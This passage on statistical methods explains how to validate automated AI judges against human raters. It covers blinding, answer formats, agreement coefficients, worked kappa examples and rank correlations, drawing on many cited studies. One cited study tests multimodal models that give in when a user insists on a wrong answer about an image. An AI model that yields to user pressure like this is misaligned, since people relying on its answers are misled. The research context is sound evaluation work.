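A few of the VisionQ questions named a method, as in "compared to MobRecon", which could have revealed to raters which image came from a competitor. The criterion did not depend on these names, so Vu and colleagues could remove them before the human study without losing anything.

Blinding was harder in the video benchmark. Inbasekar and colleagues labelled the clips "Video A" and "Video B", randomised the sides for every pair, and did not tell raters which models they were comparing. However, clips from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast lasted about eight seconds, while those from the other five models lasted about five. Raters had to watch the looping clips for at least ten seconds, so the difference would have been easy to notice in the 250 of 750 pairs it affected. Anyone who knew the models' usual clip lengths could have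 identified Veo.

The researchers considered cutting Veo's clips to five seconds but decided against it. Many prompts describe a sequence of actions, and the extra three seconds may let Veo complete more of it, which is a real advantage. They discuss clip length only as a possible bias in the quality comparison, but it may also threaten blinding, since raters could identify Veo by its longer clips.

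When masking would remove part of what the study measures, the team can have people rate both the original and the masked replies. Different raters should see each version, so that nobody remembers the other, and the judge should score both versions too. If the human difference is 0.5 with both versions, the revealing words made little difference. If it falls from 0.5 with the original replies to 0.2 with the masked ones, raters may have responded to the condition, or the masking may have removed real warmth. The team cannot tell which from these two differences alone, and should report both differences.

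Using raters who do not know the hypothesis makes the first explanation less likely. They can infer from "your drawing" whose drawing it is, but not that anyone expects the reply to be warmer. Showing each reply on its own also helps, because a rater who never sees "your drawing" next to "the drawing" is less likely to notice that the study has two conditions.

The team can also test how well the blinding worked by showing raters the pairs again after the last rating, explaining the two conditions and asking which condition produced each reply. Asking earlier would reveal the hypothesis. With one answer for each of 200 pairs, random guessing would get about 100 right, and rarely more than 114. A result of 150 would show that the replies contain clues to their condition.

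Those clues may include the warmth itself. If replies under A are warmer, and raters assume that people speak more warmly to an artist, they will guess the condition well even without words such as "your". A better test uses only pairs in which the raters found both replies equally warm, since correct guesses there must come from something else. Raters can also say what gave the condition away, so the team knows what to mask.

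### The question

The raters and the judge should answer the same question. If the judge rates warmth from 1 to 7, raters need the same scale, definition of warmth, and examples of a 1, a 4 and a 7. Asking them which reply is more flattering would test a different claim and reveal the hypothesis.

Inbasekar and colleagues told raters to judge how faithfully each video followed its prompt, "not visual polish". Their automated judge averaged scores for up to 16 qualities, including lighting, colour harmony and two other aspects of visual appeal. The human and automated ratings of a video could therefore differ even if neither was wrong. The otherwise careful instructions asked raters to put the main action ahead of the background and to ignore flaws that both clips shared, and they included a worked example.

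Raters and the judge also need the same information. In VisionQ, the raters first saw only what the judge saw. For 79 questions, a second screen then added a reference image, such as the original photograph. The first answer was locked before this screen appeared, so the extra information could not change it. Agreement with the answer key rose from 58.2% to 64.6% for one rater and from 43.0% to 55.7% for the other. The researchers point out that some of the increase may come from looking at the same question twice.

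Even a clearly worded question may influence answers less than expected. When Vu and colleagues replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?", six automated judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. The judges may have been choosing the better-looking image whichever question they were given. The researchers did not run this test on people, but it would be easy to do. A separate group of raters could choose the "better" reply to each drawing. If their answers nearly matched those of the group rating warmth, the warmth ratings might just reflect general approval.

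### The answer format

Raters can score each reply separately or compare the two replies to a drawing.

| Format | What one drawing yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Direction and size of the difference | Small differences may vanish between points on the scale |
| Forced choice | Direction only | Guesses look like preferences |
| Choice with a tie option | Direction, or no visible difference | Raters differ in how readily they call a tie |
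| Choice with degrees, such as "slightly" or "much" better | Direction and rough strength | Raters use the degrees differently |

Rating each reply separately suits the claim that D is 0.6, because subtracting the ratings gives a human difference in the same units. Each rater should score both replies to a drawing, well apart and in random order. A generous rater adds about the same amount to both scores, which mostly cancels in the subtraction. If different people score the two replies, differences in their generosity add noise to the result.

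Having raters choose between two replies can detect smaller differences than having them rate each reply separately, as it does with automated judges, but it also makes leaks in the blinding easier to notice. A team that needs both the direction and the size of a difference can collect separate ratings for all 200 pairs, then have other raters choose between the replies in some of them.

How a study handles ties can change the measured win rate. Suppose raters find the two replies equally warm in 40% of pairs and prefer the reply under A in 70% of the rest. With a tie option, A wins 42% of the pairs, B wins 18%, and 40% are ties. With forced choice, and raters splitting the tied pairs evenly, A wins 62% and B wins 38%. A leads by 24 percentage points either way, but the forced-choice result doesn't show how many votes were guesses. Raters may also split the ties unevenly. If they pick the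 longer reply when unsure, and replies under A are always longer, A's share rises to 82%. Randomising which side each reply appears on doesn't remove this bias, because raters can still see which reply is longer.

When raters can choose a tie, their measured agreement with the answer key depends on whether ties are included in the total. Vu and colleagues gave two raters a "cannot tell / tie" option. On the 126 questions that passed a later check of the answer options, one rater used it 0.8% of the time and the other 30.2%. The rater who rarely used it agreed with the key more often across all 126 questions (57.9% against 47.6%), but less often when counting only the questions each rater decided (58.4% against 68.2%). The rater who chose ties more often seems to have skipped questions that the other guessed. Both calculations are valid, but reporting only one gives a misleading impression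 of how well people agree with the key.

Inbasekar and colleagues used forced choice with three degrees of preference, and told raters to pick "slightly better" when they saw no real difference. One rater chose "much better" for 5.2% of pairs and another for 62.6%. Averaging these degrees would give the second rater far more influence. The researchers ranked the models by the direction of each vote alone, which avoids that problem but counts a guess between two equal clips as a full win.

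### How many raters and items

Rating more pairs makes the average human difference more precise. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across drawings, the 95% interval around the average is about ±0.42 with 50 pairs, ±0.21 with 200 and ±0.10 with 800. With 200 pairs, a human average of 0.4 would clearly differ from zero, but its interval would reach just above 0.6, so the team could not confidently say from the human average alone that the judge had overstated the gap.

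Adding raters for the same pairs reduces the noise in each pair's rating but not the variation between drawings. The number of raters needed for a given reliability depends on how well they agree. Measuring agreement requires at least two raters, and a study with only two needs a rule for settling disagreements.

The number of raters can also overstate how many people shaped a result. Seven people voted in the video study, but three of them judged all 750 pairs and cast 83% of the votes, while the others judged between 50 and 150 pairs each. On average, two raters chose the same video in 66.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. One of the three who judged every pair, a co-author, did so twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. Having each rater judge even 30 or 40 pairs twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from raters changing their minds.

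Small samples are especially a problem when a study has many conditions. Gao and colleagues compared human and automated differences for 12 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering. The differences correlated at 0.887 and had the same sign in 10 of the 12 cases. For single responses, the correlation between human and automated scores was slightly higher, at 0.927. Few studies test differences directly, as this one does, but each of its 12 values is based on only ten questions. The values are also not fully independent, since both directions of steering are compared with the same unsteered responses. If raters scored those responses too high, both differences would be too low.

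Some additional pairs can test the raters. The identical-conditions check works for people as well as for judges. If both replies to a drawing come from condition B, raters should find no difference on average. A few pairs with one plainly warm and one plainly cold reply will reveal raters who are not reading. To reduce inattention, Inbasekar and colleagues' website locked the voting buttons for ten seconds and suggested a break after every 50 pairs.

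### Fixing the analysis in advance

A team should write down its analysis plan before anyone starts rating, and preferably publish it with a date, because once the ratings are in, the team can nearly always reasonably justify whichever calculation makes its judge look best. The plan needs to state how many pairs people will rate, how to combine their ratings, what to do with ties, which comparison is the main one, and how large a disagreement would count against the judge. Without a fixed number of pairs, the team could keep collecting ratings until the agreement looked good enough.

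Rules for excluding items can matter as much as the treatment of ties. Vu and colleagues sensibly left 24 of the 150 rated questions out of their main analysis because a check had found problems, such as an input image among the answer options. One rater agreed with the answer key on only 29% of the excluded questions, and the other on 4%. Including them would have lowered the first rater's overall agreement from 57.9% to about 53% and the second's from 47.6% to about 41%. If a team applies such a rule before seeing the ratings, readers can be sure the results did not influence it.

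The plan should also say how the team will calculate its margins of error. Inbasekar and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the human ranking by repeatedly resampling single votes, treating each vote as independent. Their intervals are probably too narrow, because many votes concerned the same pair of videos and every prompt appeared in 15 pairs. Vu and colleagues resampled whole source papers, keeping all the questions from each paper together. The equivalent here is to resample whole drawings, keeping both replies and all the ratings for each drawing together.

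## Agreement among the raters

The simplest measure of agreement among raters is how often two of them give the same answer, but raters who guessed would also match some of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971, corrects for these chance matches.

### Working out Fleiss' kappa

Suppose three raters each compare the two replies to ten drawings and answer "A warmer", "B warmer" or "no difference".

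| Votes (A / B / no difference) | Number of drawings | Agreement on each drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-0-0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2-0-1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0-3-0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-1-1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0-0-3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the share of rater pairs that match. Three raters form three pairs, and with a 2-0-1 vote only one of the three pairs matches. For r raters, of whom n_j choose answer j, the agreement on drawing i is

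P_i = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (r(r − 1))

The average over the ten drawings is the observed agreement, (5 + 2/3 + 1 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.767.

Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. Of the 30 votes, 20 went to A, 4 to B and 6 to "no difference". Two votes drawn at random in those proportions would match with probability

P_e = (20/30)² + (4/30)² + (6/30)² = 0.502

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

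κ = (0.767 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.53

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of raters for every drawing, but they can be different people. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, points out that with two raters it reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, although many textbooks describe it as an extension of Cohen's kappa, the usual coefficient for two raters. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own mix of answers, while Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers. The two are usually close unless some raters use an answer much more than others do.

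### When nearly everyone prefers the same condition

Now suppose the votes are 3-0-0 for eight drawings and 2-0-1 for the other two. Observed agreement rises to 86.7%, and no rater chooses B. But 28 of the 30 votes are for A, so chance agreement is 87.6% and kappa is −0.07.

With answers recorded as A or B, kappa measures whether raters agree on which drawings differ from the rest. The only exceptions were two "no difference" votes on different drawings, so the raters showed no such agreement. The negative kappa here does not mean that they contradicted each other. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives kappa's lower limit as −P_e/(1 − P_e), which depends on chance agreement, unlike a correlation's fixed limit of −1.

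The team could instead record each vote by the side of the screen where the preferred reply appeared. Suppose A was on the left for four of the eight unanimous drawings and for one of the other two. The votes are now 14 for left, 14 for right and 2 for "no difference". Observed agreement is still 87%, but chance agreement falls to 0.44 and kappa rises to 0.76.

Both values are correct. The −0.07 applies to claims about which drawings have the largest differences, and the 0.76 to the claim that people can tell which of two replies is warmer. A study must therefore state which coding it used, and should ideally report both. Otherwise, a strong and uniform preference for A, which may be what the team hoped to find, will look like poor agreement among the raters.

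Recording choices by side works only if every rater of a drawing sees the same layout. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) varied which of two chatbot responses came first and recorded each choice as first or second, so two people who preferred the same response could receive opposite labels. On these labels, a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts every mismatch equally was 0.01 for spoken responses and 0.03 for written ones. On the same people's numerical ratings, alpha was 0.32 for spoken responses and 0.23 for written ones.

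The same problem affects comparisons between people and automated judges. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to give emotional support in conversations that include images and compared its replies with those of an earlier system, FIRES. The human verdict matched an automated judge's in 74.7% of 450 conversations, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.316. The human verdict favored FACES in 75.3% of conversations and the judge's in 80.2%, so the two would have agreed 62.9% of the time by chance.

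The low kappa is informative because a rule that always answered "FACES" would have matched people 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did. On a second set of 300 conversations, raw agreement was lower (71.7%) but kappa was higher (0.441), because the preference for FACES was weaker. If each system's replies had appeared equally often on each side, calculating kappa from the side chosen rather than the system chosen would give 0.56 for the first set and 0.57 for the second, so the judge was about equally good at finding the preferred reply in both sets. It was much worse at identifying the conversations in which people did not prefer FACES.

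Ren and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 among their three human raters on the first set, computed from the raters' "raw labels". The raters chose "Candidate A", "Candidate B" or a tie, with the order of the systems randomised, so these labels could record either the system chosen or its position. Based on the final verdicts, a kappa of 0.62 would mean about 85% raw agreement if the labels were systems and about 78% if they were positions.

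### Choosing a coefficient

| Answers | Suitable coefficient | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, equal number of raters per item | Fleiss' kappa | Falls when one answer dominates |
| Categories with one very common answer | Fleiss' kappa together with Gwet's AC1 | AC1 can hide disagreement about the rare answer |
| Ordered answers, or some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on how far apart the answers are assumed to be |
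| Numerical ratings | Intraclass correlation | Falls when the items differ little |

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With q possible answers and p_j the share of votes for answer j, it uses

P_e = Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / (q − 1)

AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one answer becomes dominant, which keeps AC1 close to raw agreement, according to *ragR* (2026), a paper describing software for evaluating AI systems that answer from retrieved documents. For the eight unanimous drawings and two split ones, AC1 is 0.86.

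A high AC1 can give too favourable an impression of agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to the "Complete" criterion only 11.8% of the time, and AC1 was 0.846 while kappa was 0.411. Those figures imply that another annotator agreed with a no about 93% of the time but with a yes only about 48% of the time. If a study depends on finding the rare cases, kappa describes its data better.

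Krippendorff's alpha can treat some disagreements as worse than others. It is defined as

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between raters of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between votes drawn at random from the whole study. In the ten-drawing example, a vote for A is further from a vote for B than from "no difference". If the three answers count as +1, −1 and 0, and disagreement is the squared distance between them, alpha is 0.69, compared with a kappa of 0.53. Alpha is higher because most of the disagreements were between A and "no difference".

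*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, treats using ordinary Cohen's kappa on an ordered scale as an error, because it counts a near miss the same as an opposite answer. Its advice, which applies equally to human raters, is to use the ordinal form of alpha for ratings from 1 to 5 by three or more judges, and the general form when ratings are missing or the number of raters varies between items.

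For warmth ratings from 1 to 7, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is usually more useful. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six forms, which differ in whether the raters are treated as a sample from a larger population, whether a constant gap between two raters counts as disagreement, and whether the figure describes one rater or an average of several.

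The best choice for the drawings is to compute the ICC on score differences. Each rater scores both replies for each drawing, so the team can subtract one score from the other and measure how well the raters agree on the difference. An ICC on single replies could be high because everyone recognises the warmest and coldest replies in the set, even if raters disagree about the gap within each pair.

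The ICC has a similar problem to the prevalence problem. If raters all see a gap of about one point for every drawing, there is hardly any real variation between drawings, and the ICC will be close to zero even though the raters agree. Reporting each rater's average difference would show that agreement.

When raters score single replies, the team should also calculate agreement separately for A and B, because one condition may be harder to judge and a single pooled coefficient would hide any difference in agreement. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people answer test questions with both the image and the question text, with only the image, or with only the text. Fleiss' kappa was 0.76 with both, 0.56 with the image alone and 0.63 with the text alone. The items and the number of raters also differed between these conditions, so the missing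 information may not explain the whole drop.

### Labels and intervals

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". James notes that there is no universal agreement on these thresholds. The thresholds also don't adjust for prevalence or for how votes are coded. The votes that gave a kappa of −0.07 when coded by condition gave 0.76 when coded by screen side, which would move them from below "fair" to "substantial".

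An interval is more informative than a label. Gwet gives a method that needs only the table of votes. For each drawing, compute

κ*_i = (P_i − P_e)/(1 − P_e) − 2(1 − κ)(P_ei − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

where P_ei is the average overall share of the answers that the drawing's raters chose. For a 2-0-1 vote in the original example, it is (0.667 + 0.667 + 0.2)/3 = 0.511. The average of the κ*_i values is kappa itself, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of drawings is its standard error.

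For the ten drawings, the standard error is 0.25, and the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to beyond 1, the highest possible value. Ten drawings are enough to illustrate the calculation but not to show that the raters agreed more than chance would predict. With 200 drawings in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.43 to 0.64.

Some widely used software instead calculates the standard error with a 1979 formula that is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero. For the ten drawings, this formula gives 0.14, little more than half the correct value. Gwet tested both methods by drawing samples of 10 to 50 items from a simulated population with a known kappa of 0.56. Nominal 95% intervals based on the 1979 formula contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for the newer method.

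Resampling whole drawings, as described earlier, is an alternative that works for any of the coefficients. Neither method shows how much the result would change with different raters. A simple check is to leave out one rater at a time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever rater was left out, so no single rater was responsible for the level of agreement.

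### How averaging raters raises reliability

Kappa and alpha describe how well individual raters agree, but most studies use an average or majority of several raters, which is more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rater and the raters' errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement among raters on preferences between chatbot responses. They took 100 conversations with two responses each. One group of people read the responses, and another listened to them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated the responses on an unnumbered slider from 1 to 100. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, with about nine ratings per response.

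The ICC for one rater was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. For the average of about nine raters, it was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. The Spearman-Brown formula reproduces both averaged values from the single-rater ICCs and also gives the reliability for other numbers of raters.

| Raters per response | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
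| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

With three raters, a common number in validation studies, about half of the variation in average text ratings would be noise. The first few additional raters improve reliability the most. Going from 9 to 20 raters more than doubles the cost and raises reliability by only about 0.1. These figures are for ratings of single responses, and the difference in ratings between two responses to the same prompt may be less reliable.

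A team can rate a small pilot set, estimate r, and solve the formula for the number of raters it needs:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If one rater's warmth differences have a reliability of 0.3, reaching 0.75 requires seven raters. At the earlier rate of $240 for three raters on the 200 pairs, seven would cost $560. The extra raters are worth paying for if the team wants to know which drawings have the largest human differences, because noisy ratings limit how strongly any automated score can correlate with them. If only the average difference matters, the money is usually better spent on more drawings.

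### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can come from careless raters, an unclear question, replies that are nearly equal, or people who want different things. Each cause needs to be handled differently, but an agreement coefficient alone doesn't show which one is present.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal models give in when a user insists on a wrong answer about an image. Three of the authors labelled 200 cases without seeing one another's labels or the automated judge's. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 both for whether the model's answer had given in to the user and for whether its reasoning had.

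When the model had given in during its reasoning, the raters also chose which of five kinds of step had gone wrong first, such as reading the image or deferring to the user. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.35 to 0.46 on this question. The same people labelled the same cases, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Locating the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning is harder than seeing that the model gave in. The intervals are also wide, because each pair of raters had only 60 to 67 such cases in common. The judge's kappa with individual raters was similarly low, at 0.28 to 0.48.

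As authors, these raters also knew the definitions and the purpose of the study in detail. Outside raters might not reach 0.87.

Agreement can be close to zero even on a question that sounds simple. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) showed 115 volunteers two pairs of items at a time, made up of words, images or one of each, and asked which pair's items were more similar. Cohen's kappa was 0.056 on comparisons with two votes, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.077 on those with three.

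Kappa was low because people agreed about as often as they would by chance: on the 161 comparisons with two votes, the two people matched 52.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for random votes. The paper attributes the low values partly to the near-even split between the two answers, which it says makes chance agreement high. But an even split makes chance agreement as low as it can be with two options (a 90/10 split would raise it to 82%). The paper also reports a majority for one answer in 75.7% of the comparisons with more than one vote, but an odd number of votes always produces a majority, even if the votes are random.

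The raters' answers were not entirely random, since comparisons with 11 or more votes split less evenly than coin flips would have. In principle, enough raters could recover this weak consensus. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) shows that one form of kappa is algebraically the same as Scott's pi and also an intraclass correlation, so the Spearman-Brown formula applies at least roughly. By that formula, raising reliability from 0.077 for a single rater to 0.75 would take about 36 raters per comparison.

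Li and colleagues interpret much of the disagreement as genuine diversity in how people see similarity. They may be right, but nobody judged the same comparison twice, so, as they acknowledge, they can't separate diversity from individual noise. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time but match each other only 60% of the time, they have stable but different views. If they also repeat their own answers only 60% of the time, the answers are mostly noise. In the video benchmark described earlier, the one rater who judged every pair twice was far more consistent than different raters were with one another. This suggests differences of taste, though the evidence comes from only one person.

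To catch careless raters, Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a sensible response and a nonsensical one, and excluded the 13% of audio participants and 9% of text participants who preferred the nonsensical one. This check missed some careless raters. In a follow-up in which participants also heard the earlier conversation in one voice, the single-rater ICC fell to 0.03, which the researchers traced to a group who gave nearly the same rating to everything. Very short response times and ratings that barely vary are therefore also worth checking for.

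The analysis plan should state the rules for excluding raters, and those rules should never exclude people simply for disagreeing with the majority. Excluding them would raise kappa even if they had rated carefully, and it would remove the people whose tastes differ.

Even careful raters with the same tastes disagree about nearly equal replies. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, when an AI model's average ratings of two responses differed widely, a single person favored the same response as the full panel on 76% to 78% of prompts, compared with 49% to 52% when the AI ratings were close. The paper suggests saving money by using fewer raters where the gap between AI ratings is large. That is reasonable for collecting training data, but a validation study should use the same number of raters for every drawing, because otherwise the human ratings would be noisiest where the judge's scores differ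 most.

If the disagreement is mainly a matter of taste, more detailed instructions can reduce it, but they may also change the question. Ren and colleagues asked for one overall preference based on empathy, fit with the image, choice of strategy and helpfulness. Two raters who weigh these differently can disagree without either being wrong. Giving raters fixed weights would raise agreement, but their ratings would no longer show what each person preferred overall. It may be better to report how the votes split and to recruit raters who resemble the people the study is about.

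### Why high agreement does not prove validity

Raters can agree because they share a bias. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, longer responses received higher ratings in both groups, and the effect was about 40% larger for text than for audio. If the ratings are not meant to reflect length, this effect is a shared error, which violates the Spearman-Brown formula's assumption of independent errors. Averaging nine raters' scores would not remove it, but would measure the combination of quality and length more reliably.

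Reliable ratings can still depend on whether people read or hear the responses. In that study, readers and listeners judged the same words, and each group's average ratings were fairly reliable, but the two groups preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Part of this mismatch is probably noise in the differences between responses. But in a statistical model of the ratings, the effect of listening also varied from prompt to prompt by more than noise would explain. If users will hear a model's replies, even excellent agreement among people who read them is weak evidence about which replies users would prefer.

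Instructions can also increase agreement while making the ratings less valid. If a team told its raters to score warmth by counting exclamation marks, kappa would be close to 1, and an automated judge that also counted them would match the raters almost perfectly, even though neither the raters nor the judge would be measuring warmth.

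## Comparing human and automated differences by rank

Once the team knows how far its raters agree, it can check whether the judge's differences match theirs. The team usually starts with the rank correlation between D and the human difference. Rank correlation compares only order, so the judge and the raters don't have to use the 7-point scale in the same way. For the same reason, the correlation can be perfect even when the judge is badly wrong.

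### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b

Suppose six of the drawings have the differences below. Rank 1 is the smallest difference, and tied drawings each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Drawing | Human difference | D | Human rank | Rank of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Harbour | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Bridge | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Portrait | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
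| Tree | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. If r_i is the human rank of drawing i, q_i is the rank of its D, and 3.5 is the average rank, then

ρ = Σ(r_i − 3.5)(q_i − 3.5) / √(Σ(r_i − 3.5)² × Σ(q_i − 3.5)²) = 7.75 / √(16.5 × 16.5) = 0.47

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Many textbooks give a shortcut based on the squared gaps between ranks, but it is exact only when there are no ties. Here the shortcut would give 0.50.

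Kendall's tau-b compares the drawings two at a time. Six drawings allow 15 comparisons. In 8 of them the two measures put the drawings in the same order, such as the cat above the tree, and in 3 they put them in opposite orders. Two comparisons are tied only in the human differences and two only in D. If S and O count the same and opposite orders, and T_h and T_d count the comparisons tied on one measure only, then

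τ_b = (S − O) / √((S + O + T_h)(S + O + T_d)) = (8 − 3) / √(13 × 13) = 0.38

Comparisons tied on both measures drop out of the formula.

Tau is easier to interpret than rho. Without ties, τ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of comparisons that the judge and the raters order the same way. A tau of 0.38 would therefore mean that they agree on 69% of comparisons. The conversion is only approximate when there are ties. In the table, the judge and the raters agree on 8 of the 11 comparisons without ties, or 73%.

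For moderate correlations, tau is typically about two-thirds as large as rho, so a tau of 0.4 in one paper may describe about the same agreement as a rho of 0.6 in another.

### Direction agreement

Direction agreement is the share of items on which D and the human difference have the same sign. It is useful when a team cares more about whether the judge and the raters favour the same reply than about the order of the drawings. Dai and colleagues used it in their business study.

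In the table, the human and automated differences have the same sign for the cat and the harbour, and both are zero for the portrait. Counting the portrait as a match gives 3 out of 6, or 50%. Leaving out every drawing where either difference is zero gives 2 out of 3, or 67%. Leaving out only the drawings where the human difference is zero gives 2 out of 4, or 50%. The analysis plan should state how ties are handled, and the paper should report how many items were ties.

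Scores with many decimal places are almost never exactly equal, so a study has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested automated measures of image captions against more than 6,000 human comparisons, and set the threshold so that each measure produced ties about as often as the annotators did. This is fair to measures with different scales, but each measure's threshold then depends on the same human labels it is tested against. A team could avoid that by choosing the threshold on a separate set of items.

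As in the comparison of FACES and FIRES, direction agreement must be higher than a rule that always picks the same side would achieve. Dai and colleagues used only answers from GPT-5.4 mini. The majority choice matched the automated scorer in 76% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa among the 30 blinded evaluators was 0.78. The results for the five individual tasks are more informative than the overall result.

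| Task | People preferred the answer with charts | Majority matched the scorer | Scorer's average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the company's problem | 58% | 71% | +0.03 |
| Ranking the evidence | 76% | 82% | +0.08 |
| Allocating the budget | 41% | 74% | −0.08 |
| Forecasting risks | 79% | 81% | +0.22 |
| Justifying decisions to the board | 74% | 78% | +0.19 |

For risk forecasts, always choosing the answer with charts would have matched people's preferences about 79% of the time, almost as often as the scorer did. For budget allocation, the scorer matched them 74% of the time, while always choosing the answer without charts would have matched them at most about 59% of the time. This larger gap is the study's best evidence that the scorer can predict which answer people will prefer.

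These figures are provisional because the paper has several inconsistencies. Its discussion includes paragraphs about an unrelated odour study. It gives the average effect of charts on risk forecasts as 0.27 in the text and 0.24 in a table. The five agreement rates average 77.2%, not the 76% reported. Two of them, 71% and 81%, are impossible with 50 pairs per task, since each pair accounts for two percentage points.

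### What rank correlation cannot detect

Suppose people's differences for five drawings are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the judge's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so rho and tau are both 1. But the judge's differences favor A on every drawing and average 3, while people's average 0. The signs match on only two of the five drawings.

Adding a constant to every D or multiplying every D by a positive number leaves the ranks unchanged. Rank correlation therefore cannot confirm the team's main result, that D averages 0.6. Pearson's correlation, which is also 1 in this example, has the same limitation. A later section covers what can shift a score's zero point.

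Conversely, rho, like the intraclass correlation, may be close to zero when the gap is about the same for every drawing, even if the judge gets the direction and the average right.

A study should therefore report direction agreement and the two average differences alongside rho or tau. For the six drawings in the first table, the human average is 0.5 and the judge's is 1.17, more than twice as large. A scatter plot of D against the human difference, with both zero lines drawn, makes most of this easy to see.

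Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniICL*, are among the few who correlate human and automated differences directly. They trained an existing model, BAGEL, on a new dataset to create UniICL, which interprets and generates images after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Fifteen evaluators compared the two models' outputs on 350 tasks without knowing which model produced which. Each vote counted as 1 for a UniICL win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The researchers correlated the average vote on each task with the margin between the two models' automated scores.

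Rho was between 0.81 and 0.91 for all nine task types that needed a subjective score, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. These are high values for single items. The paper doesn't report how many of the 350 tasks were of each type. If they were evenly divided, each type would have about 39 tasks, and a rho of 0.81 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

The correlations show that the automated margins are larger where people prefer UniICL more strongly, but not that the automated scores have UniICL's average lead right, because the paper gives neither direction agreement nor the average human preference. This matters because the two scorers with the highest correlations, HPSv3 (0.913) and Q-Align (0.887), also helped select UniICL's training images. Training on images that a scorer rates highly could raise that scorer's ratings of UniICL on every task by more than it raises human ratings,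 and rho would not change if the increase were uniform.

### When the differences run the wrong way

A negative correlation can mean that an automated score rewards what people dislike. In *Seamless Interaction*, Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) found one for a popular measure of lip movements. They had built models that animate a person's face during a conversation. Each of 61 conversations had five versions, four from models and one that reproduced the real person's movements. Comparing every version of a conversation with every other gave 610 pairs of 20-second videos. Eighty-one participants watched the pairs and rated which video looked better on a scale from −2 to 2, and each pair received five ratings.

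The researchers calculated the difference in automated scores between the two videos in each pair and correlated it with people's preferences for overall lifelikeness. The two scores were FFD, which measures how far the generated facial features are from real ones (lower is better), and Sync-C, which measures how well the lips match the speech (higher is better). The Pearson correlation was 0.56 for FFD and −0.31 for Sync-C.

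The paper doesn't state which video's score the researchers subtracted from the other's, or whether they reversed the sign of FFD because lower values are better. If they treated both scores alike, opposite signs would mean either that both scores matched people's preferences or that both went against them. Other results make it more likely that only Sync-C went against people's preferences. Participants preferred a model that attended to short windows of the conversation over a similar one without that limit. In a separate automated test of the two designs, the windowed version had the better FFD (0.17 against 0.26) but the worse Sync-C (1.95 against 2.48).

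A developer who used Sync-C to choose between these two designs would therefore probably pick the one people like less. Lip movements are only one part of lifelikeness, so Sync-C may still measure them well.

The paper's rank correlations also look mislabelled. It gives a tau of 0.573 and a rho of 0.406 for FFD, and −0.328 and −0.223 for Sync-C. Tau is normally smaller in magnitude than rho, and swapping the labels would give the usual ratio in both cases. A worked example for one pair of videos would resolve both this problem and the missing sign convention.

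### Items and systems

Agreement can look very different for single outputs and for averages over whole models. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, evaluated 28 AI systems on 140 research tasks that combined a question with images. Their automated evaluator picked the same report as the majority of three annotators in 73.5% of pairs. When they averaged the scores for each system, the correlation between automated and human averages was 96.4%. (This is a Pearson correlation, not a rank correlation.)

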